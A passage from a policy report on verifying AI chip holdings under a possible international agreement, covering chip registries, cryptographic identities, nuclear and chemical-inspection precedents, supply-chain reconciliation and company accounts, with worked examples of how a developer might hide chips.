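A registry could instead open an entry at one of several points in a chip's manufacture and installation:

| Trigger | Who would report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Foundry | How many working chips the wafer will produce |
| Passing electrical test | Foundry or testing company | Failed dies that someone later finds a use for |
| Packaging | Packaging plant | Dies sent to an unregistered plant |
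| Board assembly | Server maker | Loose packages kept as spares |
| Delivery | Design partner or server maker, and developer | Chips diverted on the way or sent to an undeclared address |
| First power-on | Developer | Chips in storage, and any the developer keeps quiet about |

Parties other than the developer can confirm the early triggers, but these occur before the chips are finished. A foundry can report wafer starts months ahead, which gives useful warning but not a chip count. An electrical test identifies the working dies, but a die that fails can sometimes run with its faulty parts switched off, and the developer, as the chip's designer, can decide later which failed dies are good enough to use. Only the developer can confirm first power-on, though the chip certainly exists by then.

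The best time to open a chip's registry entry is at packaging, because this is the first stage that produces accelerators to count and the plant usually belongs to a company other than the developer. The plant would record an identity for each finished package and name the customer. The entry would then be updated at board assembly, delivery and installation, so if a chip never arrived, someone would have to explain its open entry. A registry that began at power-on would have no record of that chip.

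This still depends on the plant's honesty, and some plants are less independent than others. If Beijing wanted to hide production, a Chinese packaging plant's report would be little more reliable than Huawei's own. Packages that fail their final test also have to stay in the records until someone destroys them, because the plant may be able to salvage a few.

### Registering the factories

The verifying body can't collect reports from packaging plants unless it knows which plants exist. Scher and Thiergart's "supply chain registry" would help because it lists factories, not chips. After a thorough study of which companies and bottlenecks matter most, companies at key points in the chip supply chain would have to register their production facilities with a central verifier. The list of foundries would be short, since fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

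Scher and Thiergart combine this list with other measures. Firms would document when components are transferred or stored along the supply chain. Inspectors and cameras in fabrication plants would check that each plant has its declared capacity and is not making or shipping anything unauthorized. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track major inputs such as EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so that a state couldn't easily equip a secret factory. Scher and Thiergart are less sure about tracking raw materials, which may not be specific enough to AI.

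The factory list suits in-house chips because a plant has to register regardless of who its customers are or whether the chips are sold. But the list also needs to cover companies that order chips without manufacturing them. Broadcom orders TPUs this way, so a list of production facilities could leave out Broadcom and its records of what Google ordered. The factory list also has to supply data to the ownership registry, which Scher and Thiergart describe separately. If a packaging plant reports only a monthly total, the verifying body knows that the chips exist but not which registry entries to expect from each developer.

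### Proving which chip is which

The cheapest identifier is a serial number, printed on the package or stored inside the chip. Serial numbers help catch honest mistakes, but Scher and Thiergart warn that basic ones are not secure against an adversary. Anyone can print a label, and an operator could change its own software to display a false number.

A cryptographic identity is harder to copy. The chip contains a secret number called a private key, and the registry has a matching public key. To check the chip, the verifying body sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the verifying body uses the public key to confirm the signature. The number is different each time, so an old answer can't be reused.

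The check proves only that the device that answered had the key. If engineers extract the key, a cheap computer can answer from the rack while the real accelerator works at a secret site. Nvidia's H100 already has a private key, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against a capable state with physical access to the hardware.

Physical fingerprints rely on tiny random differences between chips from the same production line. A circuit called a physical unclonable function measures these differences and turns them into responses that the maker can't easily reproduce in another chip. The registry stores some responses when the chip is new and compares them with the chip's responses later. Inspectors could also photograph the microscopic texture of the package, a method that wouldn't depend on the chip's circuits. In a data center, though, a heat sink or cooling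 plate usually covers the package, so inspectors would have to take machines apart and could only check a small sample this way.

These identifiers are less trustworthy on in-house chips. Nvidia designs the key storage in its GPUs, so a customer that wants to cheat has to break it. A vertically integrated developer designs the key storage itself, writes the chip's software and runs the machine. It could keep a copy of every key, or build a fake fingerprint circuit that calculates its responses from a formula. It could then give two chips the same identity, or keep a chip's registry entry active after the chip had left the building.

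The verifying body should therefore record identities at the packaging plant, before the developer receives the chips. Each chip would generate its own key there, with an inspector present. Outside experts would also have to search the design for hidden ways to read the key. Scher and Thiergart say securing the supply chain may require countries to evaluate each other's chip designs and test the finished chips. A developer would then have to show its newest accelerator to experts whom a rival government trusts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that robust identities would take one to three years and might require new or modified chips. Until then, a registry would have to rely on serial numbers, backed by seals and cameras.

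### How chemical inspectors dealt with "captive use"

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, faced a similar problem with products that never leave their maker. Its member states declare certain chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. Schedule 1 of the convention lists chemical weapons and other high-risk chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 lists dangerous chemicals that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 lists those that it does. A site has to make a declaration if, for example, one of its plants produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year.

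Some factories make a listed chemical in one step and use it up in the next without taking it out of the equipment, which is called captive use. The convention didn't make clear whether such a factory had "produced" the chemical, so governments could give their companies different answers. Negotiators knew of the problem by 1992, when they included a document on captive use in the papers they passed to the commission preparing for the OPCW, but it remained unsettled for more than a decade.

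In January 2004 Germany circulated a paper with examples, including the synthetic painkiller pethidine, which can be made by a published route that passes through a Schedule 1 chemical. A cable from the US embassy in The Hague (2004) gives the American delegation's account of the discussion that March. Delegates appeared to agree that captive Schedule 1 production was already declarable. But several, including those from Canada, India, Denmark and Italy, worried about "rules for the sake of rules", since nobody had shown that any company was producing the chemicals this way. Germany answered that nobody could rule out such production, because the recipe was public. The Americans didn't know of any current production either, but thought the question deserved more work.

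The member states dealt with the less dangerous chemicals first. The OPCW's *Understanding of the Concept of "Captive Use"*, which they adopted in November 2004, defines production of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to include intermediates, by-products and waste that a plant makes and consumes within one manufacturing sequence. The chemical must be stable enough to isolate, even though the plant does not normally isolate it. The stated reason for the rule was that states might otherwise apply the convention unevenly. Governments had until January 1, 2005 to apply it to Schedule 2 chemicals, and another year for Schedule 3.

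For Schedule 1, the diplomat leading the talks referred the question to the OPCW's scientific advisers, who agreed in March 2005 to study it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Seventh Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2005). On November 1 they reported that they knew of no current examples. Because such processes might appear in the future, the member states still adopted the same definition for Schedule 1 nine days later, in the OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of "Captive Use"* (2005).

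Outside a special small-scale facility, a plant may make no more than 10 kilograms of Schedule 1 chemicals a year. The decision to count captive production means that a drug factory could exceed this limit even if it never has much of the chemical at any one time. The member states left the limit unchanged and told the OPCW's Executive Council to act quickly on any request to change it for a particular chemical. An agreement that capped a country's total computing power would face the same problem, since counting in-house chips could immediately put a country over its cap.

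In the United States, the rule applies directly to companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Production of Intermediate Schedule 1 Chemicals* (2012) explains that a facility making more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year must declare intermediates and accept inspections, but need not declare a "transient intermediate", which exists so briefly that nobody could isolate it even by dismantling the plant. The bureau still knew of no company doing this. In a 2015 presentation to diplomats, Timperley and Forman gave another possible case, the painkiller ketobemidone, which chemists can make from a nitrogen mustard listed in Schedule 1.

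A chip agreement could usefully adopt the principle that a company's duty depends on whether someone could remove a product and use it elsewhere, even if no one does. It could define production to include any covered accelerator that a firm makes or commissions for its own use. The definition would need no exception for transient products, because even an unpackaged die can be stored for months.

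The comparison also fails because a captive chemical is used up in the process, while a chip works for years and can be moved. A yearly quantity is therefore enough for a chemical declaration, but a yearly production figure for chips gives inspectors little idea of where the chips are now. Chip declarations should still be easier to check than chemical ones, because inspectors can go back and look at a chip, and because an in-house chip passes through several firms, often in several countries, while a captive chemical stays in one plant.

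Rules for declaring in-house chips would be harder to negotiate than the OPCW's Schedule 1 rule. The OPCW's members were interpreting a treaty they had already joined, and the rule affected no known company, yet they still took 13 years from the 1992 document. In-house accelerators are a large business for some of the world's richest companies, which would contest the wording in detail. The precedent also doesn't show that such a rule catches cheats, because neither the OPCW's advisers nor the American bureau knew of a Schedule 1 case to which it would apply.

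### Chips that are older than the registry

A chip registry would have to start with millions of accelerators that are already in racks and were never inspected at a packaging plant. Scher and colleagues would require owners to report their existing chips, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from companies including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, startups such as Cerebras, and server makers such as Dell. They don't name Google or Amazon, whose sales records would leave out the chips they kept. To check in-house fleets, the verifying body would have to ask design partners and packaging plants what they delivered.

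Announcing a start date for the registry also gives developers a reason to hide chips before that date, and chips hidden then would never be registered, so a later check against the registry wouldn't show them as missing. The agreement could instead use a reference date in the past, before talks became serious. Each developer would declare the chips it had on that date and all those it had received, moved or scrapped since. A false declaration would then have to contradict old records, some of them held by suppliers. Scher and colleagues also want governments to track domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before any agreement takes effect.

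Even an honest developer with a million chips will overlook some in a warehouse or laboratory and find them after making its declaration. Parties could have, say, six months to add forgotten chips without penalty. A cheat could also use this period to declare hidden chips, which would be a good result. Chinese companies might need such an amnesty more than American ones, because a company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting that someone had broken US export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

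Old chips will also have weaker identities. Inspectors can read their serial numbers, seal their racks and record any public keys, but they can't know whether the developer copied the private keys years ago. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger fix: enclosing each existing accelerator in a tamper-proof case with a secure second processor. Opening the case could destroy the chip. They expect the cases to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

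As a declared fleet grew, chips from before the registry would make up a smaller share of it. If the fleet doubled every year, they would make up at most an eighth of it after three years. Hidden chips would remain a problem, because they would keep working for as long as their owner could maintain them.

### A year in the example firm's registry

The two entries below are from the example firm's registry. One is for a chip that was already running when the registry opened, and the other is for a chip made later.

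| Field | Older chip | Newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Model A, 10^15 operations a second | Model A, 10^15 operations a second |
| Identity | Serial number, read in the rack | Serial number, public key and fingerprint, recorded at the packaging plant |
| Site | 4 | 7 |
| Rack and slot | Rack 1,127, slot 38 | Rack 212, slot 5 |
| Status | In use | In use |
| Owner | Example firm | Leasing company |
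| Operator | Example firm | Example firm |
| First reported by | Example firm | Packaging plant |

During the first year, the firm replaces 1,000 of its 16,000 racks. It sells some of the old chips and destroys the rest. Another 20,000 chips fail and go for repair, and 14,000 of them are back in their racks by the end of the year.

| Event | Firm's total | In racks | In storage, transit or repair |
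|---|---|---|---|
| Opening declaration | 1,024,000 | 1,024,000 | 0 |
| Packaging plant registers new chips | +64,000 | – | +64,000 |
| Firm removes 1,000 old racks | – | −64,000 | +64,000 |
| Firm installs 1,000 new racks | – | +64,000 | −64,000 |
| Chips fail and go for repair | – | −20,000 | +20,000 |
| Repaired chips return | – | +14,000 | −14,000 |
| Firm sells old chips | −16,000 | – | −16,000 |
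| Firm destroys old chips | −48,000 | – | −48,000 |
| End of year | 1,024,000 | 1,018,000 | 6,000 |

The total is the same at the end of the year as at the beginning, although the registry recorded 290,000 changes, almost 800 a day. The 16,000 sold chips remain in the registry under their new owner. The 6,000 chips still out for repair should be on a shelf in a declared workshop, and an inspector should ask about any that have been there for most of the year.

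The 48,000 destroyed chips need the closest attention. If the firm shredded 37,760 of them and sent the other 10,240 to its secret eleventh site, every figure in the table would stay the same. The draft treaty requires a certificate for each destruction, so inspectors would check each chip against its registry entry before watching it being shredded. But these chips are older than the registry, and their entries contain only a serial number. The firm could label 10,240 dead chips with the serial numbers of the missing ones and shred those instead.

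## Reconciling chip counts with foundry, packaging and memory records

The example firm could fake the destruction of 10,240 chips only because it had that many dead chips to shred instead. Most dead chips come from chip factories, which usually belong to companies other than the developer. A verifier can use those companies' records to work out how many chips the developer should have, then compare that with the number the developer declared. Nuclear inspectors check declared uranium and plutonium in the same way.

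### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. From time to time it also measures everything inside. The IAEA (2022) gives the rule for the period between two such stocktakings:

unaccounted difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Removals include shipments, waste and accidental losses. Inspectors make their own measurements to check the operator's figures.

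At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the difference is almost never zero, so the IAEA compares it with the error it expects from that type of plant. The expected error (one standard deviation) is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for a waste store. Where the material stays in separate, intact items, such as the fuel assemblies in most reactors, the difference should be zero. Any other result needs investigating, although the cause may be only a clerical mistake.

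Finished chips can be counted individually, so measurement error can't explain a shortfall. Suppose a packaging plant starts a quarter with 12,000 of the example firm's chips in its store, makes 256,000 more and ships 250,000. It should have 18,000 left. If inspectors count 17,360, then 640 chips are missing, enough to fill ten racks. Allowing the firm the 1 percent measurement error expected of a plutonium plant would mean overlooking 10,240 chips, as many as its entire secret site holds.

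Inspectors should also keep a running total of the differences found in each period, as the IAEA does, because steady diversion accumulates while honest mistakes tend to cancel out. If the firm diverted ten racks a quarter, it could fill its secret site in four years.

Journalists may already have found such a difference among merchant chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites Bloomberg reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The reporting suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. A verifier can use the seller's invoices to work out how many merchant chips a company received, but has to reconstruct that number for in-house chips from several suppliers' records.

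### From wafers to chips

Wafers are items too, but a verifier needs the yield to turn a count of wafers into a count of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a formula for the number of wafers behind a given number of chips. Turned around, it becomes

chips = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Die yield is the share of the foundry's dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of packages that work after the packaging plant joins the die to its memory. A failed package usually wastes a good die and good memory.

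Assume the example firm's chip has one processor die and each wafer has room for 60. With a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 95 percent, a wafer produces

60 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 39.9 chips.

If the foundry reports 25,664 wafers, the firm should have about 1,024,000 chips, exactly what it declared.

This result depends on the 70 percent yield, and if the firm supplied that figure, the check provides little assurance. If the verifier knows only that the yield was between 65 and 75 percent, the same wafers could have produced anywhere from 951,000 to 1,097,000 chips. At the upper end, the firm would have 73,000 undeclared chips, enough to fill more than 1,100 racks. It could hide the 10,240 chips at its secret site by reporting a yield of 70 percent when the true figure was 70.7.

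A verifier would need to know a good deal to narrow the yield to a ten-point range. Epoch AI gives 50 to 85 percent as typical for advanced manufacturing, with larger dies at the lower end. That range would put the fleet between 731,000 and 1,243,000 chips.

Inspectors could measure the yield by retesting a random sample of wafers. If yields varied from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a sample of 1,000 would give the average to within about 0.6 points, with 95 percent confidence. Across the whole fleet, that margin of error is about 9,000 chips in either direction, barely small enough to detect the secret site. The sample would have to cover the entire production run, because yields usually improve as a factory gains experience with a chip. Otherwise the firm could apply a low first-quarter yield to the whole year.

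### Counting dies, memory and packages

A verifier that can count the parts that passed testing doesn't need to know the yield. The table shows the example fleet at each stage of production, assuming eight memory stacks per chip, four chips per board and no losses after packaging.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out working | Scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | 25,664 wafers (1,539,840 candidate dies) | 1,077,888 dies | 461,952 dies |
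| Packaging | 1,077,888 dies and 8,623,104 memory stacks | 1,024,000 packages | 53,888 packages |
| Board assembly | 1,024,000 packages | 256,000 boards | – |
| Rack assembly | 256,000 boards | 16,000 racks | – |

An honest count of tested dies removes the uncertainty about die yield, but not about packaging yield. Epoch AI puts packaging yield at 95 to 99 percent for the version of TSMC's CoWoS process that TPUs and Trainium chips use. If the example firm's true figure were 99 percent, it would have 43,000 more working chips than it declared. Counting dies therefore reduces the largest possible surplus only from 73,000 to 43,000. Only a count of finished packages can rule out the rest.

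Memory provides a separate check because it comes from different companies. Dividing the number of stacks used by eight gives the number of packages the plant attempted. If the true die yield were 75 percent and the foundry helped to hide the extra dies, the firm would still need about 616,000 more stacks to use them. It would have to persuade a memory maker to falsify its records too, or find the stacks elsewhere. Finding them elsewhere would have been difficult in late 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 97 percent of the world's HBM supply by Epoch AI's estimate. Like the die count, the memory count doesn't show how many packages worked.

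Each delivery between companies also leaves two records, one from the shipper and one from the receiver. If the memory makers report shipping 8,640,000 stacks and the packaging plant reports receiving 8,623,104, someone has to explain the difference of 16,896 stacks, which is enough for about 2,100 chips. The IAEA calls this a shipper/receiver difference and keeps a running total of such differences as well.

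Packaging and memory plants are better places to look for hidden production than foundries, because AI chips make up a larger share of their work. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 10 percent of its capacity for advanced wafers. Most of the other wafers became phone and computer processors. The chips for the secret site would need only 257 wafers. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC shipped about 3.4 million advanced wafers that year, so 257 is roughly 40 minutes of output. A foundry that recorded those wafers as phone chips would barely change its totals.

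### What an outsider can estimate

Epoch AI's dataset is the closest public equivalent to such a reconciliation, and it covers two developers with in-house chips. Epoch AI counts TPU components as Google's and Trainium components as Amazon's, even though Broadcom, Marvell and other partners help produce the chips. It estimates that Google's chips took about 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 13 percent of the total, and 8 percent of the world's HBM by value. Amazon's took about 6 percent of the HBM. Quarterly Trainium2 volumes rose from 210,000 chips to 335,000 over the year.

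A verifier couldn't use Epoch AI's wafer figure to check a declaration by Google. Epoch AI first estimates the number of TPUs, largely from Broadcom's revenue, and then calculates how many wafers they would have needed, so comparing the two figures would only compare the estimate with itself.

Estimates from other analysts give some idea of the error. Global Semi Research estimates about 80,000 wafers for Google, almost the same as Epoch AI. JP Morgan estimates 96,000, but its figure covers all of Broadcom's custom chips and may include some for Meta. Predictions are even less certain. Epoch AI estimated that Google would receive 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 261,000 to 628,000. That range spans 367,000 chips, more than a third of the example firm's entire fleet.

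The dataset also has a row called "Other" for supply that Epoch AI can't assign to any of the four designers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes it as a mix of other companies' chips, idle capacity, stockpiles and errors in the model, and recommends relying on the yearly figures more than the quarterly ones. The row can still reveal very large purchases. "Other" fell from 36 percent of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 to 15 percent in the next quarter, which fits reports that Chinese companies were hoarding memory before US export controls took effect. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks in December 2024. The example firm's secret site would need about 86,000 stacks, far too few to notice in such data.

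### Scrap and lower-grade chips

The easiest way for a developer to hide working chips from this accounting is to report them as defective. The developer or its design partner usually writes the program that tests the dies, and could set it to reject some that work. The developer could also salvage some of the dies that did fail. Salvaging a tenth of them would yield about 44,000 extra chips after packaging. Those chips would still need memory and time on a packaging line, so counts at those steps should include them. The agreement would have to treat them as ordinary covered chips with a lower score.

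Factories should therefore keep their scrap until inspectors have checked it. A count will fall short by the number of good dies the firm has already removed, and retesting can find any still waiting for collection. If the about 10,800 good dies that the secret site would need were hidden among the 461,952 rejects, retesting 200 at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, although a few genuine rejects may also pass on a second try. This is a much better use of inspectors' time than retesting 1,000 whole wafers.

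Inspectors also need to check the tester. The IAEA checks an operator's instruments by having the operator measure samples whose true values the agency knows. Chip inspectors could do the same with a wafer on which they had already identified the good dies.

Failed packages need even closer attention, since each contains memory and looks like a finished chip, so a firm could shred one in place of a missing chip. Making the example fleet left 53,888 failed packages, five times as many as the firm needed for its fraud. Failed packages should have the same status as the IAEA's "retained waste", which is material that nobody can currently recover. The IAEA keeps it under safeguards even after the operator has removed it from the plant's inventory.

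### Stockpiles and chips still in production

Even if everyone is honest, the figures won't match unless they refer to the same date. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer leaves the foundry about ten weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. If the example firm bought its whole fleet in a year, the dies for about 197,000 chips would be between the foundry and delivery on any given day. A verifier could ask every supplier to take stock on the same day, but that would be disruptive. It could instead copy the IAEA's "near real time accountancy", in which a busy plant continuously updates a list of its stock that inspectors can consult.

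Finished in-house chips may also wait in a supplier's warehouse. Epoch AI notes that Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold such stocks, which don't appear on the two companies' balance sheets. Because Epoch AI doesn't model these stocks, it says it probably underestimates what Google and Amazon consume, especially in memory. Such stocks can be large. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. If a verifier left out a similar stock at Broadcom, it could suspect Google of hiding chips that Google hadn't yet received.

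A developer that expected an agreement could buy memory and untested dies in advance and assemble them into chips later. The packaging plant would then be the only remaining source of records. The opening inventory should therefore include wafers, dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips, wherever they are.

### Second foundries

TSMC's records won't reveal undeclared chips made at another foundry. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of the world's capacity for its most advanced processes, so there are alternatives, but few. Moving a design to a different foundry takes a lot of engineering, and older processes make slower chips, but a state trying to hide a training cluster might accept both drawbacks. If the chips used HBM from the usual suppliers, the memory records could still reveal them.

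The boundary of each accounting area also has to reflect how wafers move between factories. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. They operate as a single factory, but US export rules treated them as two. An inspector with access to only one couldn't know how many of its wafers had moved to the other.

Inspectors can estimate the most chips a factory could have made. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests basing this on the factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines. For TSMC, the estimate would be far too high to be useful, since most of its capacity goes to products other than AI chips. It would be more useful at a small foundry that claimed to make no AI chips. Inspectors could also take unfinished chips from the production line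 to identify them. Wasil and colleagues point out that the obvious way to evade these inspections is to hide the factory.

### Getting suppliers to open their records

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to report the designer, product name and number of advanced chips sold each quarter, but only for designers the bureau had not yet approved. The first approved list included Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Meta and Microsoft, so the rule exempted most of the American companies that matter here. The exemption suited the rule's purpose, which was to stop Chinese buyers from ordering chips through front companies. An agreement could use much the same form without the exemption.

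The bureau also found that a foundry may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and the chip's speed can be hard to determine even with the file. TSMC could therefore count a developer's chips reliably but be unable to confirm how many H100-equivalents they amount to. The bureau warned that customers could divert dies when a separate company packages them, and it addressed this risk by having the foundry or an approved packaging company vouch for the finished product. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a foundry could confirm, among other things, that a package contained no HBM.

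Suppliers will resist sharing more, especially anything that reveals their yields. Anyone who knows the number of wafers and the number of good dies can calculate the yield. Nuclear safeguards have a partial solution. A state can ask the IAEA to draw a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without seeing the process inside. For chips, the area could include both the foundry and the packaging plant. Inspectors would count the memory stacks going in and the working and failed packages coming out, without learning the die yield. But they also wouldn't see good dies disappear inside the area, so they would need cameras and seals at every exit, which would be hard to arrange at a site that ships millions of phone processors.

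The developer could release its suppliers from their duty of confidentiality. That would open the records of orders in its own name, but not of any it had placed through a front company. To find those, the verifying body would need figures for all the AI packages and HBM that each plant produced, including those for customers with no part in the dispute. It could limit the exposure of other customers' data by receiving totals for most customers and asking for details only when the totals didn't add up.

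### Suppliers in third countries

Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because the chain depends on a few companies in a few places. This requires access to those companies, but an agreement between the US and China alone would not bind TSMC, SK Hynix or Samsung. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins at the plants that make memory and processor dies and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.

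South Korea could simply join. Article VI of the related treaty text, *If Anyone Builds It*, also gives suppliers' governments an incentive to join, because it allows parties to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to other parties. A country that stayed out would lose customers and, before long, the machines its factories need. A less drastic agreement could require developers to buy only from suppliers that open their records, whether or not the suppliers' governments had signed. TSMC would have a strong commercial reason to comply, though its government could still forbid it.

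Taiwan is the harder case because most countries, including the US and China, don't recognize it as a state. It cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. But it accepts nuclear inspections. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission says that although the island left the United Nations, it remains under IAEA safeguards through a three-way agreement with the agency and the US. In 1998, Taiwan also accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters.

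A chip agreement could copy this arrangement and let international inspectors into TSMC's plants without making Taiwan a party. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging legally than commercially, because Taiwan's reactors were never as important to its economy as TSMC is. China would want enough access to believe the figures for American developers, but Taiwan would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. The inspectors would probably have to come from other countries, and China would have to accept their count.

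## Checking holdings against company accounts

The 10,240 chips at the example firm's secret site would have cost $123 million at $12,000 each, roughly what Google pays for an Ironwood. Even a very large company has to record a payment of that size somewhere.

A verifier could look for a developer's spending on computing hardware in three places. The first is capital expenditure, or capex, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Listed companies publish the total every quarter. The second is the fixed-asset register, the company's internal ledger of those assets. It is the only one of the three that lists particular machines, but normally only the company and its auditors can see it. The third is the revenue that suppliers such as Broadcom receive from the same spending, which outsiders can look up in the suppliers' published sales figures.

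### What the published accounts merge and omit

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet planned to put about 60 percent of the year's spending into servers and the rest into data centers and networking equipment. If the third quarter followed that plan, Alphabet spent about $31 billion on servers. That sum covers Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and storage as well as TPUs, and Alphabet doesn't publish the split. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs accounted for $12 billion to $13 billion of the roughly $90 billion that Google spent in 2025, or about a seventh. The balance sheet doesn't show the split either, because it groups servers with data center land and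 buildings.

Amazon has the highest capex of the big cloud companies, but Epoch AI notes that a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Amazon's annual report separates the cloud business's new property from the rest, but its "equipment" line combines servers with warehouse machinery.

In-house chips are also cheap enough that a large purchase would be hard to see in such totals. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100. At that price, the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon had by early 2026 cost about $5.6 billion, not counting servers and buildings. Microsoft's capex in 2025 was about $110 billion, and Amazon's was higher. Amazon could therefore have bought another 1.4 million chips and raised that year's capex by only about 5 percent.

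Companies record capex when they pay for a server, which may be before or after it arrives. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company expects to use it, starts only when the asset is ready for use. Alphabet's quarterly depreciation rose 49 percent in a year, to $8.4 billion, while its capex rose 114 percent. A gap like that is normal when spending grows quickly, and it doesn't show how many chips are running and how many have yet to be installed.

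Depreciation also depends on how long the company assumes its servers will last. Alphabet raised its assumption from four years to six in 2023, and Amazon cut its assumption from six to five for some servers in 2025. If the example firm's declared fleet cost $12.3 billion, it would depreciate by $2.46 billion a year over five years, or $2.05 billion a year over six. If the firm switched from five to six, an outsider who missed the change would think the fleet had shrunk by 171,000 chips. A chip that outlives the assumption has a book value of zero but may still be training models, so the net value of a fleet is a poor guide to its computing power.

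Google records chips it intends to sell as inventory, not as property and equipment. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Rijo writes that Alphabet didn't explain the increase in its earnings release, though it did mention growing sales of complete TPU systems. The extra $10.9 billion would pay for about 900,000 Ironwoods, but the actual number of chips must be a good deal smaller, because inventory also includes the other parts of each system and Google's consumer devices. A verifier who read only the property and equipment lines would miss these chips, and Google could later decide to keep some for its own use.

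Google has also been renting computing capacity from other cloud companies because its own is short, according to S&P Global. A rented service normally adds an expense to the accounts but no asset. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's latest quarterly filing that the company has signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that haven't started yet. A lease doesn't go on the balance sheet until it starts. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment.

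The same filing mentions a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. A company normally doesn't include a minority-owned venture's equipment in its own property figures, so any chips that Crux AI bought would be on Crux AI's books. The filing also lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, but that total doesn't help with counting chips because it combines them with servers, electricity and video rights.

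The cost of designing a chip is usually missing from the property lines too, because American companies generally record it as research and development expense in the year they spend it. The recorded cost of an in-house chip therefore covers little more than manufacturing and the suppliers' profit, while the price of an Nvidia GPU also covers the cost of Nvidia's engineers. Published group accounts also leave out sales between companies in the same group. If Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design house, bills another part of Amazon for a million chips, the sale won't appear in Amazon's published accounts.

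### Testing the register

A fixed-asset register could fill many of these gaps. It normally lists each asset's description, identifying number, cost, location, date of first use and, eventually, date of disposal. The costs have to add up to the total in the audited accounts, which makes it hard to delete entries. If the example firm removed 160 racks from its register, the total would fall at least $123 million short of the general ledger, the master record of the firm's transactions, unless someone altered the ledger as well.

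Accountants set up registers to track money, so one line may cover a server, a rack or an entire order, and a company may book spare chips as supplies. Technicians usually have a more detailed database for maintenance. A verifying body would want both records, with serial numbers that match the chip registry.

Auditors check that the assets in a company's register exist by picking entries and looking for the machines. To check that the register is complete, they pick machines in the building and look for their entries. They can also trace suppliers' invoices and delivery notes to the register, and search the repair and research accounts for equipment that the company should have listed as an asset. Around the end of the year, they compare delivery dates with booking dates, since a rack that arrives on December 30 can easily be recorded in the wrong year or not at all.

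An ordinary audit would still be unlikely to find the secret site. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and a common rule of thumb is 5 percent of a year's pre-tax profit. Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the threshold for a full year would be about $8 billion, enough to buy more than 650,000 Ironwoods. Auditors use lower limits for individual accounts, but $123 million would probably be below those too. They also tend to worry more about companies overstating their property than understating it, and a developer that hides chips is understating it.

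A verifying body could use the same tests but set the threshold in chips. The most useful test would start from the suppliers' records. Suppose the suppliers shipped 16,160 racks to the example firm, including 160 that the firm sent to its secret site and left out of the register. If inspectors picked 300 racks at random from those records and looked for each in the register, they would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 160. Inspectors could check every rack at the ten declared sites without finding any of them.

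To check holdings against company accounts, the verifying body would need the developer's full asset register, including disposals, and the right to search purchase orders, delivery notes and payments. It would also need the inventory and research accounts, leases, cloud contracts, and a list of every subsidiary and joint venture. The auditors' working papers would save time, but the developer pays its auditors, so suppliers should confirm their deliveries directly to the verifying body. Insurance schedules and local property-tax returns are also worth requesting, because a developer that hid a building from inspectors may still have insured it.

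Developers would particularly dislike sharing the cost column, since it shows what they pay for chips. An accounting firm that both sides trust could confirm that the costs add up to the audited total, then pass on the list without the costs.

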